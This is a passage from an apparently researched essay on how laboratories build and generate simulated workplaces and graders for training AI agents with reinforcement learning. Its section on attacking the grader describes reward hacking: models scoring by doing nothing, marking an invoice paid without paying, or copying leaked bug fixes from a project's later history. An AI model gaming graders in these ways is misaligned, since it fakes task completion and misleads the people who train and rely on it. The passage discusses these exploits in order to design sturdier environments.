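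Ordinary jobs pose the same problem on a smaller scale, for example when a worker has to calm an angry client or negotiate with a supplier. Wang and colleagues found that tests of AI agents largely leave out these interpersonal skills, even though most jobs need them. A laboratory might therefore be able to simulate most of a purchasing manager's tasks and still miss the negotiations with suppliers that determine how much the company pays.

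The RL Feasibility Index's simulability score covers something close to Patel's condition, but it makes up only one-eighth of the total. A task that scored 1 on simulability and 8 on the other seven dimensions would have a mean of 7.125 and an index of 68, slightly higher than the 66.7 in the earlier example. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a simulable environment a prerequisite, but they defend equal weights by pointing out that a perfectly checkable task that nobody can simulate is no better for training than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can check. This seems like a better argument for basing the index on the lowest score. Such uneven scores may be uncommon, since most of the dimensions tend to rise and fall together, but a laboratory using the index would benefit from checking the simulability and verification scores separately.

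### One task statement, many versions

About 10,000 task statements remain after physical work is excluded. Laboratories already buy environments by the thousand, so building one for each statement looks achievable, at least if cost is no object. But one statement can describe a great many different tasks, so those environments may not cover every digital task in the economy.

This is true even of data entry, the occupation at the top of the index. O*NET OnLine's *Job Duties Custom List 43-9021.00* has a single statement for reading source documents "such as canceled checks, sales reports, or bills" and entering the data. A bank's cheques have little in common with a builder's invoices. Two builders may use different software or disagree about whether to enter the date on the invoice or the date it arrived. A model that enters the first builder's invoices correctly could therefore enter the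 wrong dates for the second.

Preparing a report is a more extreme case. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink point out that for a statistical assistant this means formatting tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer combines qualitative evidence with the views of many interested people. The index accounts for this by scoring the two occupations separately, but it gives all statistical assistants the same score for the same statement, whether they work for a hospital or a polling company. Such a report probably has thousands of employer-specific versions, each with its own sources, definitions and readers.

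The database wasn't designed to record this variety. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) explains that the survey's estimates help users distinguish among occupations but don't necessarily capture the subtle differences between jobs in different industries. That is reasonable for careers advice, which many people use the database for, but it is a serious limitation when estimating how many environments to build.

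Job adverts give some idea of how much O*NET's task statements leave out. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, used a language model to extract tasks from 283,484 adverts for jobs in the UK Civil Service. The 2,818 adverts for economists contained 24,048 tasks, whereas O*NET lists 13 for the occupation. Many of these must be different wordings of much the same duty, so the number of distinct tasks is surely far lower. But the adverts all come from one employer, and they leave out most of what a new economist has to learn about a department.

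Ledingham and colleagues also had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0% of the variation in these scores. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3%, and differences between roles with the same profession and grade accounted for the remaining 31% or so. These are again only language models' estimates, and they concern what AI can do now rather than what a laboratory can simulate. Still, they suggest that choosing an occupation to simulate does little to determine which tasks to put in the environment.

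*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) groups the database's task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis and record-keeping, and argues that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or role change. For example, reviewing a grant application from a prepared dossier is different from reviewing one by searching an archive for evidence, because with the dossier someone else has already decided what is relevant. A task statement usually names the activity but gives little detail about the setting. The builders of a simulated environment must therefore choose one setting among many, often without knowing how typical it is.

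Broad categories can therefore make coverage look nearly complete when it isn't. Wang and colleagues found that the 43 tests together covered 85.4% of the skills in their classification, but they counted a skill as covered if even one test task used it. The RL Feasibility Index includes variability as one of its eight dimensions, and it has the lowest average score of the eight. But the model that assigns the scores can only estimate how much the work differs between employers.

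If each of the 10,000 digital tasks had 100 versions that needed separate practice, a laboratory would need a million environments or variants of them. The 100 is only an illustration, and the real number depends on how well practice on one version transfers to others. A laboratory could estimate it for one task, such as the one about cheques and bills, by training a model on versions built from the records of 20 employers and testing it on the records of a 21st. If the model did about as well there as with the first 20, 20 versions might be enough for that task, even if thousands exist.

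## Building a simulated workplace by hand

Someone has to build every version of a task that a model practises. An accounts payable clerk, for example, checks suppliers' invoices and pays them. An invoice arrives for £5,400, but the purchase order was for £4,800. The purchasing manager agreed to the higher price by email, so the clerk should find that message and pay in full. To turn this into a practice task, builders need a working accounting program, a mailbox containing the message, an instruction and a grader. They also need to make sure a model can't score well without doing the clerk's job.

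### Studying the job

Builders usually start with people who do the job. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody describes how Mercor made an environment for corporate law. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote scenarios based on projects they had worked on.

People often can't describe habits they no longer notice, such as using keyboard shortcuts, so Meta tried recording its employees. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes software that logs US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional snapshots of their screens. According to an internal memo, the aim was to improve models where they struggle to use computers as people do, for example when choosing from dropdown menus. Meta said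 it wouldn't use the data to assess employees' performance and had safeguards for sensitive content, but it didn't say what data it would exclude.

Employees couldn't opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. Meta later let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Then an engineer found that people across the company could open the data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme, as *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 22 June. It was still suspended two months later, and Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

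One law professor told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance, while another thought European law would probably prohibit this kind of surveillance. If they're right, such recordings will come disproportionately from American offices, and models may learn American habits from them.

OpenAI has asked for finished work instead. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI wanted contractors to upload actual files from past or current jobs, along with the request behind each one. Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, says the purpose is testing agents, not training them. The material would suit either purpose, because the request can become the instruction and the file can become a reference solution. But the file may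 belong to an employer or client who never agreed to its use. OpenAI provides a tool for removing confidential details, but legal experts quoted by Storyboard18 object that contractors still have to judge what is confidential.

Builders can also buy a whole company's records. Futurism's *Whale Fall* describes founders of failed start-ups selling their Slack archives, emails and code to makers of simulated workplaces. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, has brokered more than 150 such deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). Nick Heiner, who leads work on practice environments at Surge AI, says the variety and depth of conversations matter more than the size of an archive, so one company's Slack messages may sell for more than another company's entire archive.

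A much larger archive, including about 100 million emails and half a billion Teams messages, came from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor for it with an offer of $10 million. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, object that the sale agreement covered consumers' privacy but never mentioned employees'. They work for EPIC, a privacy group that supported the flight attendants' union in court. After the outcry, Google agreed to exclude health, drug-testing and disciplinary records, remove identifying details, and accept a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the union withdrew its objection and a judge approved the sale in November. The head of one privacy company still expects someone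 to manage to connect the data points again.

These protections make an office harder to simulate realistically, since a model can't practise handling disciplinary cases on an archive that has none. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, no company has released tests comparing training on real records with the alternatives. It is therefore hard to say how much the realism matters.

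### Copying the software

A laboratory needs many identical copies of an accounting program or online shop, and it has to reset them after each rollout. It can't do that with a live site, although a live site would be the most faithful place for a model to practise. Kourabi and Patel say the infrastructure behind Kimi, a Chinese model, can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

Owners of live sites may also block agents. Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, according to Barber and Denain. Kourabi and Patel explain that agents let shoppers bypass Amazon's advertising, and that Amazon can use access to its site in bargaining. They expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict agents as far as antitrust law allows. In November 2026, the news site The Record reported that United Airlines would also block its customers' agents, citing cyber threats.

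A replica gets around this during training but not afterwards. If Amazon keeps its block, a model that shops perfectly in a copy of the site still can't buy anything on the real one. Office software is probably less affected, because the employer pays for it and has more say over who logs in.

Builders can sometimes use the real program instead of imitating it. Kourabi and Patel describe tools from a start-up called HUD that put existing software in a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. An added layer turns the model's commands, such as a click at certain coordinates, into actions in the program and sends back the result. This preserves the software's behaviour, including its quirks. For a website such as DoorDash, however, environment companies hire overseas developers to rebuild the pages.

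The builders then have to decide how the model will operate the software. With programmatic tools, the model sends a command such as "list unpaid invoices" and gets text back. This is fast, and the builders don't have to recreate the software's buttons. Many environments describe these tools using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). With screen control, the model gets screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. This takes many more steps, but it works on software that can't be operated any other way, and one founder told Barber and Denain that this includes some business-management systems. For websites, an option between these two is to have the model read a structured description of the page's buttons and fields.

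The model needs to practice clicking only if it will have to click at work. If the clerk's accounting program accepts commands from other software, the model can use those instead. Otherwise it will have to work the program by clicking, which is harder and which practice with commands doesn't teach.

Whichever they choose, the model shouldn't control the reset, because a model that had paid the wrong supplier could then undo the mistake by starting the day again. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a common interface in which the training system calls "reset" to begin an attempt and "step" to submit each action. Where an environment offers tools through MCP, the model gets only those tools and can't call "reset" itself.

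Copies are often bad. A researcher at one laboratory told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning they have a model generate it with little checking. The researcher said many environments are useless as a result. Some bugs could do more harm than wasting a training run. If the "pay" button in a replica ignores the first click, a model will learn to click twice, and in the real program it might pay the supplier twice.

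### Filling the workplace and writing the tasks

An AI model learns very little about a clerk's job from an empty accounting program. For Mercor's legal environment, the lawyers outlined an entire data room (the documents that lawyers go through in a deal), down to the individual messages, emails, files and file sizes. Models helped write the contents, which Mercor then loaded into copies of Google's office programs. Bespoke Labs fills its simulated firms with codebases, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads, according to Dina.

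All of this has to be consistent. In the clerk's workplace, the invoice, the accounting record and the supplier's reminder must all show £5,400, and the purchasing manager must already have worked there on the date of the email. If the purchase order is dated a week after the invoice, a careful model might refuse to pay because of possible fraud, and the grader would mark it wrong. Real companies' records do contradict one another, and coping with this is part of many jobs, but the builders should add contradictions on purpose so that the grader can allow for them.

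Other people are harder to include. Kourabi and Patel describe how builders can connect several programs and have a Slack message arrive halfway through a task, for example to ask for a change. Foody says most people he asks estimate that 60% or 70% of their tasks involve others, while perhaps 1% of tests measure how well models deal with people. These figures are rough guesses. He expects simulated co-workers to be one of the next big changes.

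Practitioners usually write the tasks as well, including the assignment, the expected solution and the scoring instructions. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought knowledge of the field and skill at prompting mattered more for this than expertise in machine learning. One suggested that a very heavy user of AI tools may know better than an AI researcher where models start to fail.

The wording of a task can matter as much as its content. The data firm Turing built an environment called Calendar Gym, in which a model schedules meetings but can't see everything in other users' calendars. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that success was about 90% when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when they described the calendar in ordinary language. A colleague would say "the design team's calendar", so supplying the identifier removes part of the job. Mentioning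 the purchasing manager's email in the clerk's instructions would do the same.

### Tests and rubrics

A program can grade the payment itself by reading the accounting database after the rollout and checking that there is one new payment of £5,400 to the right supplier and that nothing else has changed. Tests like this are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they are less useful for judging quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a coding task may pass its tests even though some are much better designed than others.

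Suppose the clerk also has to write to the supplier. A test could check that an email went out, but not whether it was any good. The builders need a judging model and a rubric to grade the email. The rubric might require that it identify the invoice, give the payment date and not quote the company's internal discussion of the price.

Foody compares the writer of a rubric to a professor deciding how to mark an essay. The writer has to anticipate many good answers and dozens of possible mistakes. To check a rubric, Mercor runs ten rollouts of the model it wants to improve, scores them, and has people, AI systems or both check whether the scores match the goal. Ideally, the scores would rank a hundred rollouts in the same order as human experts would.

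He also argues that a model can't reliably write the rubric for its own training. It might get half of the criteria wrong, which he considers too noisy to learn from. Mercor benefits from this conclusion because it sells experts' time, but the reasoning is sound for work at the edge of a model's ability. A model that hasn't learned to look for the purchasing manager's approval won't make it a criterion. Foody makes an exception for fields such as cyber defence, where one agent can attack a system while another defends it and people may not need to write the grader.

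More elaborate graders aren't always better. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an experiment in which a model had to write code that draws a pelican and a bicycle. Automatic checks of the drawing's structure rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The developers added a judge that looked at the picture, but its feedback gave the model too little to learn from. Perhaps nearly all the drawings were so poor that the judge scored them alike.

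### Solving the task blind and attacking the grader

Before a task is used in training, another practitioner should try to solve it without seeing the reference solution. If they fail, the simulated workplace may be missing something the task requires, such as an approval email, or the instruction may depend on something only its writer knew. If they reach a different answer and can defend it, the grader accepts too few answers.

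In coding projects, part of this check can run automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a rule that uses the repair a programmer actually made. A task is valid if at least one test fails before the repair and every test passes after it. This proves that a solution exists and that the tests can detect it. But it doesn't prove that the instruction gives enough information to find the repair, or that the tests would accept a different correct one, so a blind solver is still useful.

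A blind solve checks that honest work can earn a high score. The builders must also check whether lazy or dishonest work can earn one. The easiest attack is to do nothing. In one variant of the clerk's task, nobody approved the higher price, so the right thing to do is hold the payment and ask. A grader that checks only that no money left the account would give full marks to a model that never opened the invoice. Another attack is to change the invoice's status to "paid" without paying it.

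Coding provides a real example of reward hacking. Builders take a software project as it was before someone fixed a bug and ask the model to fix the bug. If they leave the project's later history in the files, the model can look up the future version and copy the repair. The copied repair passes all the tests, so training makes the model more likely to search for leaked answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned both this and models searching for a solution. Purchased email archives carry the same risk. A builder who turns an old request into a task has to remove the reply and any later message that quotes it.

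Models can usually exploit the first version of a grader. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check against reward hacking. According to Barber and Denain, models were still reward hacking, though less than they had been a year earlier. Cheating that a grader misses may also affect a model's behavior well beyond the task where it learned to cheat.

### Setting the difficulty

A sound task can still be useless for training if it's too easy or too hard, because methods such as group relative policy optimization improve a model only when its attempts at the same task get different scores. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

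If a model succeeds with probability *p* and the rollouts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 64, this is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%.

| Success rate | At least one success in 8 rollouts | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

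At a 2% success rate, a laboratory that ran only eight rollouts would usually learn nothing from them. Foody prefers tasks that a model gets right once or twice in 16 attempts, a success rate of roughly 6% to 13%.

Now suppose that only one of 64 rollouts succeeds. The average score is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.016) / 0.124, or about +7.9, and each of the 63 failures has an advantage of about −0.13. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards one rollout and slightly away from each of the others. The absolute values of the 64 advantages add up to about 16. If half of the rollouts had succeeded, each advantage would be +1 or −1, and the total would be 64. By this rough measure, a task this hard gives about a quarter as much signal for the same number of rollouts.

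It also matters a great deal whether that one success was real. If a model solves a task honestly 2% of the time and the grader wrongly passes 2% of its failures, about half of the rewarded rollouts will be mistakes or cheats. If the model solved the task half of the time, the same grader would be wrong about only one rewarded rollout in 50. Harder tasks therefore need better graders, but they are usually harder to grade.

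Training also suffers when an attempt is marked as a failure for reasons unrelated to the model's work. In a project to train a model to paint watercolours with code, Sergio Paniego found that the system gave a painting zero when the rendering timed out or the scorer was unavailable. In a group of six good paintings and two timeouts, for instance, each timeout would have an advantage of −1.73, and the model would learn to avoid whatever it did in those two attempts. Paniego changed the system to leave such attempts out of the group, the Agentic AI Foundation reports.

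A task with a success rate of zero might be impossible or just very hard. Even 128 failures in a row don't prove it impossible, since a model with a 2% success rate on a task would fail that many times in a row about 8% of the time. If a blind solve shows that the task is possible, builders may want to keep it, because a model can learn to solve it after training on easier ones. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Another wanted tasks to draw on the same skills, which should help because a model that has learned to find old emails in easier tasks can already do part of the invoice task.

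Laboratories might drop a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time. By the measure above, such a task would still give over 90% as much signal as one the model completes 50% of the time, so laboratories would presumably drop it because the model has more to gain from harder tasks.

### Managing the people who build

All this checking takes a lot of people, and Barber and Denain's interviewees found managing these workers harder than recruiting them. One founder called maintaining quality while growing "the number one bottleneck", and another said it was what kept the company from earning more.

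A researcher at one of the smaller laboratories asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't just using language models. It's unclear from the interviews how often this happens. A task written by a model is likely to be one that models can already do, and if the same model writes the rubric, the rubric may contain the same mistakes as the task. A blind solver who also uses a model could miss those mistakes because that model may make them too.

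Banning AI altogether would be wasteful, and Foody says experts should use it. Mercor gives them an AI assistant that helps them see where a rollout went wrong. The expert must still decide what counts as a correct answer, and it is hard for a manager to tell from the finished task whether the expert did.

The interviews are better evidence of what worries builders than of how often those problems occur. They include no figures for how many finished tasks are impossible or have a grader that a model can game. Many interviewees also sell environments, so they have some reason to emphasise how hard good ones are to make.

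Foody says that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. If a blind solve took one working day on average, solving that many would occupy about 2,400 people full-time, not counting the work of attacking the graders. A task that only one employer has needs the same checks as one that thousands share, and people outside that employer may not know enough to do the checks.

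## Generating simulated workplaces with language models

Building and checking tasks by hand takes many people, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. A model can write an accounts clerk's invoices, mailbox and accounting program in minutes, then set a task and grade the attempts. It can also make mistakes in any of these, and no person may ever check them. Here, "generator" means the model that makes the workplace, and "learner" means the model that practises in it.

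### Starting from real documents

If someone asks a model to invent a task for a mechanical engineer, the result tends to be plausible, thin and much like the previous one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, try to avoid this by building each task around files that somebody published for another purpose. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. It takes an occupation's duties from O*NET and searches the web for public files that suit them. It keeps a record of the files it has used, so that later tasks start from different ones.
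2. The generator writes any other files the task needs, a request that reads like an ordinary message from a manager, and a rubric with about 42 items on average. The request or the files must contain enough information to decide every item.
3. A second agent, which sees only the request, the files and its tools, does the work.
4. A model scores the result item by item. Wherever the work falls short, it blames the agent, the task, the rubric or some combination of them.
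5. The pipeline repairs faults in the task or the rubric, and the agent tries again. It never changes the real files, and it ignores the agent's own failures, since a sound task can be too hard for the agent. If an item is still faulty after three rounds, the pipeline throws the whole task away.

In one of the finished tasks, a factory manager wants a workbook comparing three ways to guard a machine whose rollers could catch a worker's hand. The twelve files include the factory's measurements, its budget, and three booklets from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The engineer has to work out that a hinged guard would need about 34.8 inches of separation, but the layout allows only 14.5. The right choice is a fixed guard, which costs about $8,878 and is within the $10,000 limit. The rubric deducts points if the workbook claims to prove legal compliance.

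On average, the first version of a task had 1.66 rubric items where the fault lay in the rubric and 0.92 where it lay in the task. After three rounds, the accepted tasks had none, but the pipeline discards tasks that don't reach zero. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, did every job in the pipeline, so the blind solve wasn't really independent and could miss the model's own mistakes. GLM-5.2 might also call a rubric item too strict when the agent lacked the skill, and the repair would then remove the hardest part of the task.

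Zhu and colleagues made 20,000 tasks for 65 occupations this way. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to imitate GLM-5.2's solutions. This was supervised training without reinforcement learning, so they used the rubrics to help screen the tasks but not to score the smaller model during training.

On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, the model's Elo rating rose from 1053 to 1352. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of attempts, and on the usual scale a 299-point gap means the trained model's work would be preferred to the original model's about 85% of the time. On APEX-Agents, which sets long tasks in banking, consulting and law, the success rate rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. GLM-5.2 scores 1510 and 29.7%, so the training closed about 65% of the gap between the two models on GDPval and 72% on APEX-Agents.

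This is a good result for a model about one-twentieth the size of its teacher. But a model trained by imitation rarely surpasses its teacher, so the result is weak evidence about whether generated workplaces could improve a leading model. The tests were also similar to the training, since 63 of the 65 occupations came from the nine sectors that GDPval covers.

*GraphForge* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that ties rubric items to specific evidence in the real files. This should make the generator less likely to include unsupported claims in the rubric. The pipeline has produced about 2,100 tasks.

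### Writing the workplace as a program

Documents are enough for an engineer's report, but the accounts clerk needs software that records which invoices have been paid. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has the generator write such software in Python. The generator starts with existing collections of tasks for AI models and infers what kind of system each task would need. It then plans the system's data, its rules and the learner's tools, and writes the code for each tool. A system for the clerk might store suppliers, invoices and payments, and have a tool for paying an invoice.

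Two other models test the program. One sends it 100 requests, including invalid ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The other reads the code, looks at how the data changed and judges whether the program behaved properly. EnvScaler discards any program that passes fewer than 85% of these checks, so some of the programs it keeps may still misbehave fairly often.

The generator then fills the program with data and writes tasks based on that data, so that it doesn't, for example, ask the learner to cancel an order that was never placed. It turns each task into a checklist and writes a short function for each item, which checks the final data after the learner has finished. The reward is the share of checks passed.

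This kind of partial credit can be too generous. Suppose the clerk's task had four checks: the payment went to the right supplier, the amount was £5,400, the invoice now shows as paid, and nothing else changed. A learner that paid the £4,800 on the purchase order, without looking for the email that approved the higher price, would score 0.75 despite getting the most important part of the task wrong.

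Song and colleagues produced 191 programs to serve as training environments, along with about 7,000 tasks. At about $1 per program and 6 cents per task, the collection would cost roughly $640 in model fees. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, first imitated a larger model in 140 of the environments, then practised in the other 51 with reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 28.9 to 41.9 on a test of using tools over several turns, and from 38.2 to 44.8 on a customer-service test. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the first 20 environments improved scores the most, and adding more kept raising them, but more slowly.

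A program is at least consistent. Once the clerk pays an invoice, it stays paid unless the code has a bug. But the testing models check whether the code matches the generator's plan, and nobody checks that plan against real accounting software. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the business rules may differ from those of real systems, and that their programs don't simulate slow responses or network trouble.

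In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) generated 4,783 far more varied environments, based on business scenarios in 14 industries and 50 countries. After reinforcement learning in these environments, a small model's score rose from 12.3 to 15.7 on a test of enterprise work and from 45.9 to 56.0 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The two scales aren't comparable, but greater business knowledge is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain in mathematics. The model probably learned something more general, such as working carefully through many steps.

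In software development, a language model has much less to invent because the environments can be built from real projects. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a predecessor of GLM-5.2, describes a pipeline that collects bug reports and feature requests along with the changes programmers made in response. The pipeline works out how to install each project and run its tests, and a language model writes code to interpret the results. The pipeline then selects the tests that fail on the original code and pass on the changed code. This produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages.

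The project, the fault and the repair are all real here, so the models mostly do the setup. Clerks' work has no comparable public record showing the accounts before and after each decision. Even for some computing tasks, the GLM-5 team had to rely more on generation. For one set, an agent wrote tasks based on web pages and then ran the first checks on them itself.

### Letting a model play the software and its users

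A language model can also play the workplace software itself instead of writing a program to simulate it. When the learner tries to pay an invoice, for example, the model can read the request and make up a plausible reply. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) took this approach with a system called Simia. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a description of the tools, the format of the replies, an example rollout and a record of everything that had happened so far. o4-mini played the software, then decided whether the learner had succeeded.

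The researchers used OfficeBench, a set of tasks in programs such as Word, Excel and email, to compare practice in software simulated by o4-mini with practice in a conventional environment. A model with 7 billion weights practised on tasks that need one program and was tested on tasks that need two or three. After practice in the conventional environment, it completed 60.8% of the two-program tasks and 28.6% of the three-program tasks. After practice in the simulated software, it completed 64.7% and 34.5%.

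Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage to better feedback. When something went wrong, the conventional environment returned a fixed error message, but o4-mini's response might include a hint, such as that a meeting overlapped with lunch. Such hints can help a learner succeed for the first time. But real software rarely gives them, so a learner that practised only with a simulator that did might come to depend on them.

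The simulator can be much weaker than o4-mini. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used Qwen3-8B to write the tasks, simulate the tools and the user, and grade the attempts. Their method, TRUSTEE, makes tasks harder when the learner's average reward is high and easier when it is low. In one experiment the learner was also Qwen3-8B, so the model practised in workplaces it simulated itself. The table compares the results with those of other methods for the same learner.

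| Training method | Tool use over several turns | Airline service | Retail service | Telecom service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.9 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| EnvScaler (programs) | 44.5 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 8.8 |
| Simia (simulated tools) | 2.0 | 38.0 | 35.1 | 3.5 |
| TRUSTEE (everything simulated) | 46.4 | 26.0 | 45.6 | 17.5 |

TRUSTEE did best on three of the four tests and took 30 hours to train, compared with 170 for EnvScaler on the same eight-GPU machine. But most of its gains are small. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so a two-point gain there means one more task completed. Simia did very poorly on tool use in this comparison, despite its good results on OfficeBench, so these methods seem very sensitive to how researchers set them up.

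The grading was fairly unreliable. Tang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B grade 410 attempts whose correctness they mostly knew already. Of the attempts it passed, 28% were wrong according to the existing labels. The true error rate may be lower, because the labels also had mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 attempts that an automatic scorer had marked wrong, they found that half were right.

A model that simulates software also has to keep track of what has changed. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the current data of a simulated system, an action and the code for that action, then asked them to predict the reply and the new data. When nothing was supposed to change, the models got the data right at least 97% of the time. When three to six things had to change, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave exactly the right reply in 76.5% of cases but exactly the right data in only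 8.5%.

Paying the clerk's invoice could easily involve that many changes, to the invoice, the bank balance, the supplier's account and the payment log. A simulator might report that the payment has gone through and later list the invoice as unpaid. The learner might then pay it again and be rewarded for it. The test was strict because it required an exact match and the models answered without extended reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained a small specialized simulator that predicted the data better than all seven models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes specialization further with a model trained to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web browsers and phones. Reinforcement learning in 4,000 environments simulated by this model improved the learner's performance on two tests of agents.

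Another solution is to let a program keep the accounts and have a model play only the people, as EnvScaler does in its conversational tasks. But models are also rather poor at playing people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who acted as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to the human customers, while the people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

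The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Using a more capable model didn't reliably help. The human customers were also playing invented passengers, so a real passenger who has missed a flight would probably be even harder to deal with. A learner that practises only with simulated customers may never learn what to do when a customer refuses to answer its questions.

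### Aiming practice at the learner's weaknesses

A generator can also produce thousands of sound workplaces that no longer help the learner improve. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing human-built environment and alters it to suit the learner. A model examines the learner's rollouts, identifies a weakness and writes a change that should expose it. New rollouts then show whether the changed task is still solvable and hard enough to be useful.

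The change may alter the starting state, or limit what the learner can see or do. For example, if the clerk looks for approvals only in the inbox, the model could move the purchasing manager's email to an archive folder. If the clerk pays without opening the purchase order, the model could block payments until the clerk opens it. Researchers can also join two tasks, though the automatic process didn't include this. The original grader stays in place, so the generator can't introduce a faulty one.

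Huang and colleagues compared the altered environments with other sources of practice on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Each source supplied 300 environments. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.67% of the problems without practice, 54.79% after practice in the altered environments, 52.13% after practice in the originals and 50.37% after practice in environments from an automatic generator.

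The model's weights stayed fixed in this comparison, and it improved by writing down lessons from its rollouts and reading them during later tasks. The lead over the original environments is only 2.66 points, about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs in the paper's main experiment. The budgets were equal in the number of environments but excluded the extra rollouts needed to diagnose weaknesses and test the changes.

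A smaller experiment did use reinforcement learning, in a text game about household chores. Practice in altered environments raised average success from 85.5% to 88.4%, but on unfamiliar kinds of tasks it was slightly worse than practice in the original environments (88.8% against 89.6%). Targeting weaknesses looks like a sensible way to get more from a good environment, but it doesn't help with occupations for which nobody has built one.

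### What the generator doesn't know

A possible limitation of all these methods is that a generated workplace can contain only what the generator learned about the job in training, plus whatever it reads while creating the workplace. If neither source includes a builder who dates invoices by the day they arrive, the generator probably won't create one. Generating a million more workplaces might only repeat the same omissions.

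This worry is less serious for general skills than for knowledge of a particular job. With TRUSTEE, Qwen3-8B improved even though the simulator knew no more about the world than the learner did. The simulator had an advantage within each task because it could see the user's goal and the tools a good solution should use. When Tang and colleagues hid any of this information from the simulator, the learner did worse. Setting a problem is often easier than solving it, and reinforcement learning can train a model to do reliably what it already does occasionally.

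Other results suggest that learners mostly pick up working habits. After training on the WorkGenesis tasks, the small model averaged 44.6 turns per GDPval task, up from 24.5, which Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to more checking. Song and colleagues found that the half of their environments least like the test helped about as much as the half most like it. Tang and colleagues argue that a simulated weather service doesn't need to report Seattle's actual weather, as long as the learner practises choosing the right tool and reading the reply.

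This argument works for weather but not for everything a clerk has to know. If the generator wrongly treats an email from any manager as approval, the learner will practise paying invoices that it should hold. Real files can correct some of these errors because they contain facts that the generator may lack, and the repair step can't rewrite them to fit its assumptions.

How much real files help depends on what people publish. Safety booklets, blank forms and finished reports are easy to find, but few companies publish emails in which a purchasing manager agrees to a higher price. In the engineer's task, the OSHA booklets are real, but the factory, its measurements and its staff seem invented. In another WorkGenesis task, a video editor has to cut down a real interview from the US National Park Service. The real file helps more there because the editor works on it directly rather than just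 reading it for background.

Foody distinguishes between knowing how to do a task and knowing how a particular company does it. Public files can supply some of the first kind of knowledge but very little of the second. How much the real files help is also unknown, because the main results in *WorkGenesis* don't include a model trained on tasks that the same generator wrote without them. In their survey of environments, Li and colleagues say that researchers have established ways to check whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less to measure its diversity or how closely it matches the real world.

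Invented company rules could still be useful. A generator might create 100 building firms, each with a different rule for dating invoices. No single rule would work for all of them, so the learner would have to find out which one applied each time. That habit would help at a real building firm even if the firm's rule wasn't among the 100. I think this is the best argument for using generated workplaces to prepare models for the long tail.

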